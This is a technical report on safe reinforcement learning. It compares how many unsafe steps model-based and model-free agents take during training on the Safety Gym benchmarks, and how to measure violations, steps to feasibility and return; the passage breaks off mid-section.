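# Violations during training and sample efficiency of model-based and model-free safe reinforcement learning on the Safety Gym benchmarks

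## Safe reinforcement learning, the two families of methods and the Safety Gym suites

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns to favour behaviour that earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records danger or damage separately from success at the task. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a preset limit. An agent that does not yet know which actions are dangerous tends to find out by trying them, so training on a real robot can cause real damage.

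Safe reinforcement learning methods fall into two families. A model-free method learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, directly from experience in the environment. A model-based method also learns to predict what the environment will do next, and it uses the predictions to plan actions or to train the policy. Because a predicted crash does no harm, many researchers expect model-based methods to need fewer trials in the environment, and fewer unsafe ones. They often test this expectation on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019, and on its successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

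### The constrained problem

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The constrained version adds cost functions, each with its own limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, fold every kind of danger into a single cost and pose the problem as

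$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, T is the last step of an episode, 𝔼 is the average over many episodes, and d is the cost limit. The problem is to find the policy with the highest average return, meaning total reward per episode, among all policies whose average cost per episode is at most d. A policy that meets this limit is called feasible. In Safety Gym the cost is by default 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so the second sum counts unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues set d to 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe interactions on 2.5 per cent of steps on average.

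The limit applies to an average, so a policy that alternates between episodes with no unsafe steps and episodes with 50 is still feasible. It also applies to one policy at a time and does not count the unsafe steps the agent took while learning that policy. Ray and colleagues therefore track a separate cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training.

The problem with subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step is that nobody knows beforehand which penalty produces which level of safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

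### How model-free methods hold cost down

A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate instead of a fine, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. The agent maximises its return minus λ(J − d), where λ is the penalty weight, J is the policy's average cost per episode and d is the limit on that cost. After each round, λ becomes λ + α(J − d), or zero if that would be negative, where α is a small step size. Because λ rises only after cost exceeds the limit, it can lag behind when an agent suddenly discovers a faster and riskier behaviour. Achiam and colleagues saw this happen with the circling robot. Its cost stayed roughly within bounds until about the 350th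 round of training, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which the same paper proposes, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It computes the penalty weight from scratch at each update. CPO uses episodes that the current policy has just produced to estimate how return and cost would respond to small changes in the policy, assuming that both responses are linear. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy inside a "trust region", close enough to the old policy for the linear estimates to be good approximations. When no such change exists, CPO instead takes a recovery step that only lowers cost. The guarantee allows a new policy's cost to exceed the limit by up to √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)², where δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the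 discount factor (how much later costs count relative to immediate ones) and ε measures how much more cost the new policy's actions can incur than the old policy's in any one state. With γ at 0.99, dividing by (1−γ)² multiplies the other terms by 10,000, so the bound is very loose.

CPO and the Lagrangian methods that Ray and colleagues tested are on-policy. On-policy learning needs a lot of data because each update uses only episodes collected with the current policy, which are discarded once the update changes that policy. For the simpler robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 new steps per update, or thirty full episodes, and trained for 10 million steps.

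Off-policy methods store each transition (observation, action, reward, cost, next observation) in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on samples from it, including those collected by earlier policies. This reduces the number of real steps needed, and Lagrangian penalties work here as well. Even so, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes existing safe reinforcement learning as predominantly on-policy, for two reasons. Off-policy methods tend to underestimate future cost, which leads to unsafe policies, and the exploration that helps make them efficient has no bound on its cost. Researchers are still working on these problems. *SGPC* (2026) pulls the policy towards a nearby, safer reference policy during training, which generally reduces violations and swings in cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

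### How model-based methods work

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic loop, which is to find the policy that does best inside the learned model, run it in the real environment, and retrain the model on all the data so far. Methods differ mostly in the kind of model they learn.

An ensemble dynamics model consists of several neural networks that each predict the next state from the current state and an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) made the early case for such ensembles. On a simulated running task, its agent matched the final performance of two standard model-free algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization, with 8 and 125 times fewer samples respectively. *Constrained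 Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to Safety Gym. Each network in its ensemble trains on a different subset of the data. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce, so their spread is used to estimate uncertainty. A separate classifier learns which states are unsafe. To choose an action, a planner draws many random action sequences, runs each through the networks, discards those with predicted violations, and keeps the few with the highest predicted reward. (If every sequence looks unsafe, it keeps the least unsafe.) It then draws new sequences close to the ones it kept and repeats the process. After some rounds, the robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes its new state, and plans again.

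Camera images contain too many numbers to model well directly, so a latent world model compresses each observation into a compact internal state and predicts future internal states, rewards and costs from it. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), the agent first updates the world model on stretches of stored experience. It compresses these into internal states, and from these starting points the policy acts inside the model to produce predicted sequences. The agent uses those sequences to train two critics, networks that estimate future reward and future cost, and then updates the policy and a Lagrangian weight. After these updates, it runs a real episode and adds it to the store. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar model on images of 64 by 64 pixels in an agent called LAMBDA. Because the model is differentiable, LAMBDA can trace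 a predicted cost back through the whole predicted sequence and calculate which change to the policy would have reduced it. LAMBDA also has a Lagrangian penalty. Both families therefore use this penalty, but model-free methods apply it to costs from the real environment and model-based methods apply it to predicted costs.

Every learned model has errors, and the standard precaution is to use a pessimistic cost estimate, which adds a margin to the best estimate based on the model's uncertainty. Methods compute this pessimistic estimate in several ways.

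- Liu and colleagues count a planned step as unsafe if even one network in the ensemble predicts an unsafe state.
- As and colleagues sample several plausible world models, estimate the policy's cost under each, and use the highest figure. For reward they also use the highest, so that the agent stays curious about the task while it is wary of danger.
- Ma and colleagues add a penalty κu to the predicted cost of each step, where u grows with the model's uncertainty. After each real episode κ goes up if the cost exceeded the limit and down if it fell short.

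That last rule has the same form as the Lagrangian update, but raising λ gives all cost more weight, whereas raising κ increases the estimated cost of unfamiliar situations. A theorem shows that if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error, every policy feasible under the inflated cost is also feasible in the real environment. For environments with finitely many states, Ma and colleagues derive a penalty that achieves this with high probability, including for every intermediate policy during training. This penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. It can be so large that no policy is feasible, so in practice they use a rescaled version without the guarantee.

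### The Safety Gym tasks

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for driving forwards and backwards and another for turning. Car has two separately driven wheels, which it must coordinate both to drive and to turn. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must learn to walk first. Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal it moves to a target area, in Button it presses the lit one of several buttons, and in Push it pushes a box into a target area. A new target appears after each success.

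Every combination comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is meant for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. There are therefore 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. Hazards are circles on the ground that offer no resistance, so a robot can drive through them. Vases are fragile objects that the robot may not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move on their own. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also incurs cost. The environment changes the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

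Many papers use PointGoal1 (Point robot, Goal task, level 1). Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page specifies eight hazards and one vase, placed at random with the robot and the goal in a square three units on a side. The vase carries no cost at this level. The robot has no map, but it reads 12 numbers from its motion sensors, which Safety-Gymnasium's *Point* page lists, and 48 from three simulated lidars, one each for the goal, hazards and vases, with 16 readings per lidar. The policy maps these 60 numbers to two outputs, a push and a turn. The reward for each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, and is negative if the robot has moved away.

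Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and the goal, and driving through it takes ten steps. The hazard doesn't block the robot, but the crossing adds 10 to the episode's cost. (Safety Gym's cost per step is flat; Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page gives a cost that is higher nearer the centre of the hazard.) Going around adds no cost and earns the same total distance reward, but it takes longer. When the robot arrives, it collects a bonus and the goal moves to a new place while the hazards stay where they are, as the code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* shows. The return therefore depends on how many goals the robot reaches before the episode ends at step 1,000, so an agent that ignores cost will cut straight across. Under a cost limit of 25, the robot can make two such crossings per episode on average, but not three.

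Safety Gym connects to the MuJoCo physics simulator through mujoco-py, a Python library whose maintainers stopped updating it after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on MuJoCo directly. It kept the old robots and tasks and added two robots (Racecar and Ant), further tasks such as running under a speed limit, more realistic scenes for agents that learn from camera images, multi-agent tasks, and a set of robotic-hand tasks that runs on graphics processors. Every step now returns the cost as a separate value alongside the reward, whereas Safety Gym returned it within auxiliary information. The release also included SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

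OmniSafe is a library of algorithms that its users run on Safety-Gymnasium. It contributes no tasks to this comparison, but it is easy to confuse with the suites, partly because many of the same people made it. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts the algorithms into on-policy, off-policy, model-based and offline methods, the last of which learn from a fixed dataset with no new trials. The paper's table included LAMBDA, but LAMBDA is no longer among the four model-based methods listed on OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* page.

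### Why a model might mean fewer unsafe steps, and why it might not

The argument for expecting an advantage from model-based methods goes back to the Safety Gym paper, in which Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that model-free methods without a replay buffer "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". An on-policy agent that has stopped hitting hazards also stops receiving data about them. If its policy then drifts back towards hazards, only new violations can correct it. An agent with stored experience can keep learning from a collision that happened a million steps ago. If it also has a model, it can simulate its current policy near that old hazard and learn from a predicted collision rather than a real one. In the LAMBDA paper, As and colleagues describe their agent as learning from unsafe events in generated trajectories instead of real ones.

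An agent that took exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode, the most the limit allows, would still accumulate 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training. A method that learned the task in a tenth as many steps, at the same rate of unsafe steps, would accumulate 25,000.

Ray and colleagues' 2019 argument is mainly about memory. They name memory-based approaches alongside model-based ones as promising, and off-policy model-free methods also have a memory, in the form of stored data. If a model-based agent beats CPO, that result alone doesn't show whether the model or the stored data made the difference. Storing data is also not enough by itself. As an agent improves, safe data far outnumber the rare unsafe examples, and a classifier can then score well by labeling everything safe. Liu and colleagues keep safe and unsafe data in separate buffers to control the mix, and *Safe Reinforcement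 Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does the same so that its safety predictor can still recognize dangers encountered earlier in training.

Ma and colleagues point out, however, that an imperfect model can lead to real violations even when the agent takes only actions that the model predicts to be safe. They prove an upper bound on the gap between a policy's real and predicted cost, which grows with the model's error in the situations the policy encounters. The planner searches for plans with high reward and low predicted cost, so it tends to choose plans whose danger the model has missed. In PointGoal1, a model that slightly underestimates how far the robot drifts in a turn will predict that a path grazing the edge of a hazard is safe, and the planner will favour that path because it is short. Real data will eventually correct the mistake,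 but only after some unsafe steps. Pessimism reduces the number of these steps, but an agent that is too pessimistic avoids everything unfamiliar and never gathers the data that would improve its model.

The model is at its worst at the start of training, when it has seen the least data, and both Ma and colleagues' method and SafeDreamer begin by collecting data with a random policy. A method that finishes in a tenth of the steps may spend a much larger share of them acting on a bad model. If so, its cost per step would be higher and the saving smaller than estimated above.

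## Measuring violations during training, steps to feasibility and return

Whether a short training run with many unsafe steps per episode is safer than a long run with few depends on the measure. Suppose a run takes N steps in the real environment, with cost c_i on step i, and that these steps make up K episodes with costs C₁ to C_K. With a cost limit of d, three measures describe safety during training:

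$$\text{total training cost}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i \qquad \text{cost rate}\;\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i \qquad \text{mean excess cost}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,C_k-d)$$

In Safety Gym, total training cost is the number of unsafe steps. All three formulas use training experience, meaning everything the agent did in the environment while it learned. For a model-based agent, this includes the random actions at the start but excludes steps simulated in the learned model.

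Final return describes only the finished policy. The experimenter stops all learning, runs the policy for E separate test episodes and averages the total reward:

$$\text{final return}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T}r_{e,t}$$

Final cost is the same average, calculated from costs instead of rewards. The *SafeDreamer* experiments average over ten test episodes, while Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) average over 128 in *CRAX*, a faster suite modelled partly on Safety-Gymnasium.

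Test episodes don't reliably show how safe an agent was during training. Many agents add random noise to their actions during training to explore and drop it in tests, so they may look safer in tests than they were. Ray and colleagues therefore say any measure of safety during training should cover all of the agent's experience. The final policy can also be much safer than earlier ones. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained PPO-Lagrangian (Proximal Policy Optimization with a Lagrangian penalty) on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25. The final policy was feasible, with a cost of 19.7, but the cost rate was 0.0361, which means an average cost of about 36 per training episode.

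### The case for cost rate

Before Safety Gym, researchers had no agreed way to compare safety during training. Achiam and colleagues preferred cost curves with fewer or smaller spikes, while other groups counted how often the agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues chose cost rate, a choice they describe as "potentially controversial".

The main argument for cost rate is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. Total training cost also counts these events, but it grows with the length of the run, so it is hard to compare between agents trained for different lengths of time. The cost rate ρ is also easy to check against the cost limit d. If episodes last T steps, the average training episode met the limit exactly when ρT ≤ d, which for the usual limit means ρ ≤ 0.025.

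A run of ten million steps at a cost rate of 0.025 meets the limit on average but contains 250,000 unsafe steps. A run of one million steps at 0.05 breaks the limit, with an average of 50 unsafe steps per episode, but contains only 50,000 in total. The longer run therefore ranks better on cost rate but worse on total training cost.

I don't think either number is enough to compare the runs, because the robot presumably keeps working after training. Suppose the short run's final policy is exactly at the limit and the robot uses it for the remaining nine million steps. That adds 225,000 unsafe steps, for a total of 275,000, slightly more than the long run's total. The short run has fewer unsafe steps overall only if its final policy averages fewer than about 22 per episode. On the other hand, its robot has been doing useful work since step one million.

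Ray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in cost rate, which is that a much longer run can mask a bad start by lowering the average. If an agent trains for a million steps at a cost rate of 0.05 and then for nine million at 0.01, its overall cost rate is 0.014, even though the first thousand episodes averaged twice the cost limit.

### Oscillation and excess cost

Ray and colleagues also concede that cost rate does not show whether episode costs oscillate. A run in which every episode has a cost of 25 and a run in which episode costs alternate between 0 and 50 both have a cost rate of 0.025. With a limit of 25, the steady run has no excess cost, but the alternating run exceeds the limit by 25 in every second episode, so its mean excess cost is 12.5 per episode.

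Lagrangian methods are prone to swings in cost above and below the limit, because the penalty weight peaks just as cost comes back down to the limit and then pushes it well below. The weight then falls, cost climbs again, and the cycle repeats. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments with the standard update. They measured the overshoot by adding up, over training, the amount by which each successive policy's average episode cost exceeded the limit.

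Theorists had met the same problem. A measure that lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones allows "error cancellations", a term from *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) experimentally compares a plain primal-dual algorithm, which adjusts a penalty weight much as a Lagrangian method does, with a version modified to damp its oscillations. The plain algorithm did better on the measure that allows cancellation, but worse when safe episodes could no longer offset unsafe ones, because its oscillations never died out and its total violation kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

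The measured excess depends on whether one averages the costs before or after removing the part below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and an unchanging policy has an episode cost of either 0 or 50, with equal probability, depending on the layout. The method of Stooke and colleagues averages first and gives an excess of zero, because the average cost equals the limit. The per-episode formula gives 12.5, so it reflects differences between layouts as well as instability in learning. Both would matter to someone whose robot breaks at the fortieth collision in an episode, but a paper has to specify which version it uses.

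The sum that Stooke and colleagues use also depends on how many policies a run goes through, so an algorithm that updates twice as often can score twice as high for the same behaviour. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this by averaging over training and dividing by the limit:

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(0,\,\hat C(t)-d\big)\,dt$$

Here Ĉ(t) is the average episode cost of the policy after t steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the limit by half the limit on average. They applied this to four model-free methods on a task in which a simulated humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit. Three of the four exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four satisfied it at the end. (Ĉ comes from evaluation episodes, so this is an estimate of how safe the successive policies were, and not a count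 of what happened in training.)

Excess cost does not count unsafe steps in episodes whose cost stays within the limit. A run in which every episode has a cost of 25 and a run in which every episode has a cost of 0 both have zero excess, although only the first contains unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues therefore reject measures that count only cost above the limit, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, whatever the limit is.

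### Ranking runs and averaging over tasks

Ray and colleagues rank any agent whose final policy meets the cost limit above any agent whose final policy breaks it. If two agents both meet the limit and trained for the same number of steps, one dominates the other if it is better on final return or cost rate and at least as good on the other.

The second rule often can't rank two feasible agents, because neither dominates if one has a higher return and the other has a lower cost rate. It also requires an equal number of steps, so it can't rank a model-based run of one million steps against a model-free run of ten million, which is the comparison of interest in many papers. The first rule lets a small difference in cost decide the ranking, since an agent with a final cost of 24.9 beats one with 25.1 whatever their returns. Ray and colleagues relax this rule when they compare algorithms over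 many tasks, accepting an average violation "within noise of zero".

For those averages they need a common scale, because a return of 10 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. They divide each result by a reference value for the same environment E:

$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^E} \qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\,J_c^E-d)} \qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E}$$

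J_r and J_c are the average return and cost per episode at the end of training, and ε (10⁻⁶) prevents division by zero. The reference values come from ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization, which does not take cost into account. They are its average return and cost over the last five rounds of training, and its cost rate at the end. A score of 1 thus means the same result as an agent trained without regard to safety. For violation and cost rate, lower is better.

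Over all 18 constrained environments, CPO scored 0.784 for return, 0.593 for violation and 0.646 for cost rate. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24, 0.026 and 0.245. CPO's return score was more than three times as high, but its violation was still more than half the reference agent's, so it ranks below PPO-Lagrangian under the first rule.

An average of this kind can hide a complete failure on one robot. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.24 is the average of 0.348 on Point, 0.373 on Car and 0.0 on the four-legged Doggo. The reference values come from runs of 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. A model-based agent that stops after one million steps needs a reference cost rate from the unconstrained agent's first million steps. Otherwise, its normalised score mixes two different stages of learning.

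### Steps to feasibility

None of these measures gives the time an agent needs to become safe. There are at least three reasonable ways to define it.

- **First crossing** is the number of steps at which average episode cost first falls to the limit or below.
- **Sustained crossing** is the number of steps after which average cost stays at or below the limit until training ends.
- **Joint crossing** adds a minimum return, and requires the policy to meet both conditions from then on.

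The made-up run below shows how far apart they can be. The limit is 25, the minimum return is 10, and each row is an average over the 100 most recent training episodes.

| Environment steps | Average episode cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 55 | 6 |
| 300,000 | 70 | 14 |
| 400,000 | 38 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 24 | 13 |
| 600,000 | 31 | 15 |
| 700,000 | 22 | 8 |
| 800,000 | 20 | 11 |
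| 900,000 | 23 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 15 |

The first crossing comes at 100,000 steps, when the robot is barely moving. The robot then learns to reach the goal, hitting many hazards on the way, and slowly learns to avoid them. It meets both conditions at 500,000 steps, but not in the next row. The sustained crossing comes at 700,000 steps, when the return is only 8, and the joint crossing at 800,000. By then the robot has taken 26,800 of the run's 31,200 unsafe steps. I think 26,800 is the most useful single number for this report's question, because it counts the unsafe steps taken before the robot was both safe and useful.

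*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) uses a measure close to the joint crossing. It counts the steps until return varies by less than a set amount within a window, and the policy must also meet the constraint at that point. The measure sets no minimum return, so an agent that meets the constraint would pass even if its return settled at zero.

All these definitions are sensitive to noise. If a policy's episode costs are 0 or 50 with equal probability, an average over ten test episodes has a standard error of about 8, and an average over 128 has one of about 2. With ten episodes per check, a policy whose true average is 20 will often appear to break the limit, and one such error near the end of training can delay the measured sustained crossing by hundreds of thousands of steps. Using more test episodes helps, as does a rule that tolerates an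 isolated lapse. A run that drops below the limit only at its last check could also be wrongly counted as a sustained crossing, so a sensible rule requires several consecutive checks below the limit.

Some runs never meet the cost limit and reach the target return at the same time. Suppose five runs have a budget of one million steps each, and three meet both criteria after 400,000, 500,000 and 600,000 steps, while two never do. Leaving out the two failures gives an average of 500,000, which makes the method look faster than it is. Counting them as one million gives 700,000, but this is only a lower bound, because those runs would have needed more than one million steps, if they succeeded at all. It is safer to record them as "more than one million" and report the median of all five runs, here 600,000, along with the fact that three out of five succeeded. If most of the runs fail, the median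 is "more than one million".

Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed without using a threshold. Their metric, reward efficiency, is the average return over all of training divided by the best final return of any constrained method on the task. An agent that learns early scores higher than one that catches up at the end. The score is relative to the methods compared, so adding a stronger one changes it. It also needs to be reported with a safety measure, because P3O, the method with the highest average efficiency, had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one.

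### The robot that stands still

The minimum return is needed because doing nothing is usually safe in these tasks. *SafeDreamer* notes that the robot starts each episode safely away from obstacles, and that a human can immediately see that staying put is a feasible solution. A robot that never moves therefore tends to be feasible from the first step to the last, though a moving gremlin might still run into it. Without a minimum return, it would beat every agent that learns the task, whether measured by the first or the sustained crossing.

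Some trained agents score well on safety without learning the task. On DoggoGoal1, Latyshev and colleagues trained several model-free methods for five million steps. CPO finished with a return of 0 and a cost of 0, as did PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2. Their own model-based agent, SPOWL, reached a return of 19.0 at a final cost of 0.3. CPO also had a lower cost rate than SPOWL, 0.0224 against 0.0286, though CPO's rate varied a good deal between runs. A comparison based only on final cost and cost rate would therefore favor CPO, which had learned nothing. The ranking rules of Ray and colleagues don't place SPOWL above CPO either. They leave the two unranked relative to each other because each is better on one measure, and they place both above every agent whose final cost exceeds the limit, however well that agent does the task.

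*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) marks the agent with the highest return among those that meet the cost limit. After three million steps on CarButton, one of the two agents tested had a return of 0.8 and a cost of 58.8, and the other had a return of −1.6 and a cost of 4.0. Only the second meets the limit, so the paper marks it despite its negative return, although neither agent has learned the task in any useful sense.

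Other researchers apply minimums when they mark the best results in their tables. For the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, *SB-TRPO* (2025) highlights the best reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50 per cent, and the best safety only among methods with positive reward. Zero is a low minimum for reward, since a robot can exceed it by drifting a little towards the goal in each episode. A fixed fraction of the unconstrained agent's return would be more demanding. Researchers should choose the minimum before they see the results, because the choice changes the number of steps they report. In the made-up run above, the joint crossing comes at 700,000 steps with a minimum return of 8 and at 900,000 with a minimum of 14.

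### How long each violation lasts

Cost rate and excess cost both ignore the order of unsafe steps within an episode. A robot that drives through the middle of a hazard for 20 steps in a row incurs the same cost as one that clips the edges of 20 hazards for one step each. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that the long crossing is worse because it is likely to do more harm and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. They measure such runs of unsafe steps with the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

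To compute it, they first find the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each training episode and divide it by the length of the episode. For the two robots above, in episodes of 1,000 steps, this gives 0.02 and 0.001. Next they take the highest of these values in each rollout, the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates:

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

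D is the rollout, m_τ is the longest unsafe series in episode τ, and l_τ is the episode's length. Averaging the highest tenth of the rollout values in each third of training gives three numbers that describe the worst episodes early, midway and late in training.

Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) can distinguish between agents with the same cost rate. Eckel and colleagues designed a small navigation task with 50-step episodes, and on its hardest level CPO and the off-policy method WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which means that in their worst episodes CPO spent about 10 steps in a row in the forbidden area and WCSAC spent about 25.

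EMCC is hard to compare between on-policy and off-policy methods here, because the on-policy methods collected 10 or 20 episodes per rollout and the off-policy methods only one. The worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode, even if the two agents behave identically, so the calculation inflates EMCC for on-policy methods. This bias can't explain the result for CPO and WCSAC, because CPO is on-policy and still had the lower EMCC. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointCircle1, the on-policy TRPO-Lagrangian had about half the cost rate of the off-policy SAC-Lagrangian (0.17 against 0.33) but a far higher EMCC in the last third (0.58 against 0.21). Some of that gap may come from taking the worst of 20 episodes. Grouping every method's episodes into batches of the same size before taking the maximum would remove this bias.

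A low EMCC doesn't show that an agent is safe. On three levels of the small task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive through the forbidden area by the shortest route. It finished with a cost of 9 per episode against a limit of 5, but had the lowest EMCC of all the methods late in training, at about 0.2. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. Whether duration matters depends on the kind of damage. If a danger zone makes a robot overheat, one long visit damages it more than many short ones, but even a brief collision with a vase may break it.

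### What a comparison should report

A comparison of model-based and model-free methods needs at least the following numbers for each method and task, each reported with the number of seeds and a confidence interval. These numbers do not measure harms that the cost function leaves out.

- The number of real environment steps, including any random steps at the start, with the episode length and the cost limit.
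- Total training cost and cost rate, both from training experience.
- Mean excess cost, with a note on whether it comes from single episodes or from averages.
- Final return and final cost from the same test episodes, and how many episodes there were.
- Steps to the joint crossing, the minimum return it assumes, the total training cost up to that point, and the share of runs that reached it.
- EMCC for each third of training, with equal batches of episodes for every method, wherever a long violation does more harm than several short ones.

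## Choosing model-free baselines

A model-based agent can score well on all of these measures simply because the baseline is weak. Two common baselines, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, come from the experiments published with Safety Gym in 2019. Model-free methods have improved since then, most of all by needing less data.

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, with a cost limit of 25, three seeds per environment and runs of 10 million steps (100 million for Doggo). PPO and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) ignore cost, and both restrict how far one update can move the policy. The other three were CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The table gives final scores relative to plain PPO, which scores 1 on every metric.

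| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

TRPO-Lagrangian earns higher returns overall than PPO-Lagrangian, at a slightly higher cost rate. On the Point robot, it had both a higher return (0.565 against 0.348) and a slightly lower cost rate (0.274 against 0.278). Both methods had low returns on the crowded level 2 environments (0.153 and 0.126). Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and warned readers not to treat the scores as the best each could achieve.

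CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly every environment. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because CPO had kept to its limits better than a Lagrangian method in the original CPO experiments. They attribute theSafety Gym result to approximation errors, which can keep the cost above the limit indefinitely. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost after each update is 10 higher than CPO predicts. A policy with a predicted cost of 25 then has an actual cost of 35. At the next update, CPO tries to lower the cost by 10, but the same error cancels the reduction and the cost stays at 35. CPO recalculates its penalty weight from scratch at each update, so earlier misses don't affect it. A Lagrangian method keeps increasing its weight as long as the measured cost is above 25, regardless of any predictions. Ray and colleagues also left out a component of the original CPO, a learned predictor of failures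 that helped to shape the cost.

Newer results suggest that whether CPO meets its cost limit depends on the kind of task. In the tables on OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page, which give final results after 10 million steps at a cost limit of 25, CPO met the limit on all six velocity tasks and exceeded it on all eight navigation tasks, with costs between 28.8 and 48.9. The cost estimate CPO gets from a batch of episodes is probably much noisier in navigation tasks, because cost there depends on occasional contact with randomly placed objects, whereas in velocity tasks it depends directly on the robot's speed.

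On Doggo, plain PPO learned to walk to its targets, but no constrained method learned to do so safely. TRPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.054, barely better than PPO-Lagrangian's zero. CPO's return was 0.552, but with a violation of 1.065 it ended slightly further above the limit than PPO.

Ray and colleagues don't explain the failure on Doggo, but a plausible cause is that the robot learns to stop moving before it learns to walk. They designed Doggo so that even random actions keep it upright and move it around, which means it can stumble into hazards long before it can walk deliberately. The penalty weight rises during this stage, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to stop moving. Once the robot stops, it gathers none of the experience it needs to learn to walk.

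Some results from CRAX, the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, fit this account. In one task, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. On the hardest level, every method that met the cost limit had a return of 0.1 or less, while plain PPO reached 15.6 at a cost of 136. They also tried imposing the limit only after half the training steps. This helped on one of four tasks, a two-legged robot on a path with hazards, where training with the limit from the start had made the robot too cautious. On a reaching task, it left all but one method above the limit. Training without a limit also adds unsafe steps, so it is a poor remedy if the aim is safety during training. The model-based agent SPOWL later learned DoggoGoal1 within its cost limit, so the failure on Doggo is not inherent in the task.

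### Steadier penalty weights

The ordinary Lagrangian weight is a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. To damp the swings in cost that it causes, Stooke and colleagues added two terms in 2020. If g_k is the amount by which average episode cost exceeds the limit at update k (negative when it is below), the new weight is

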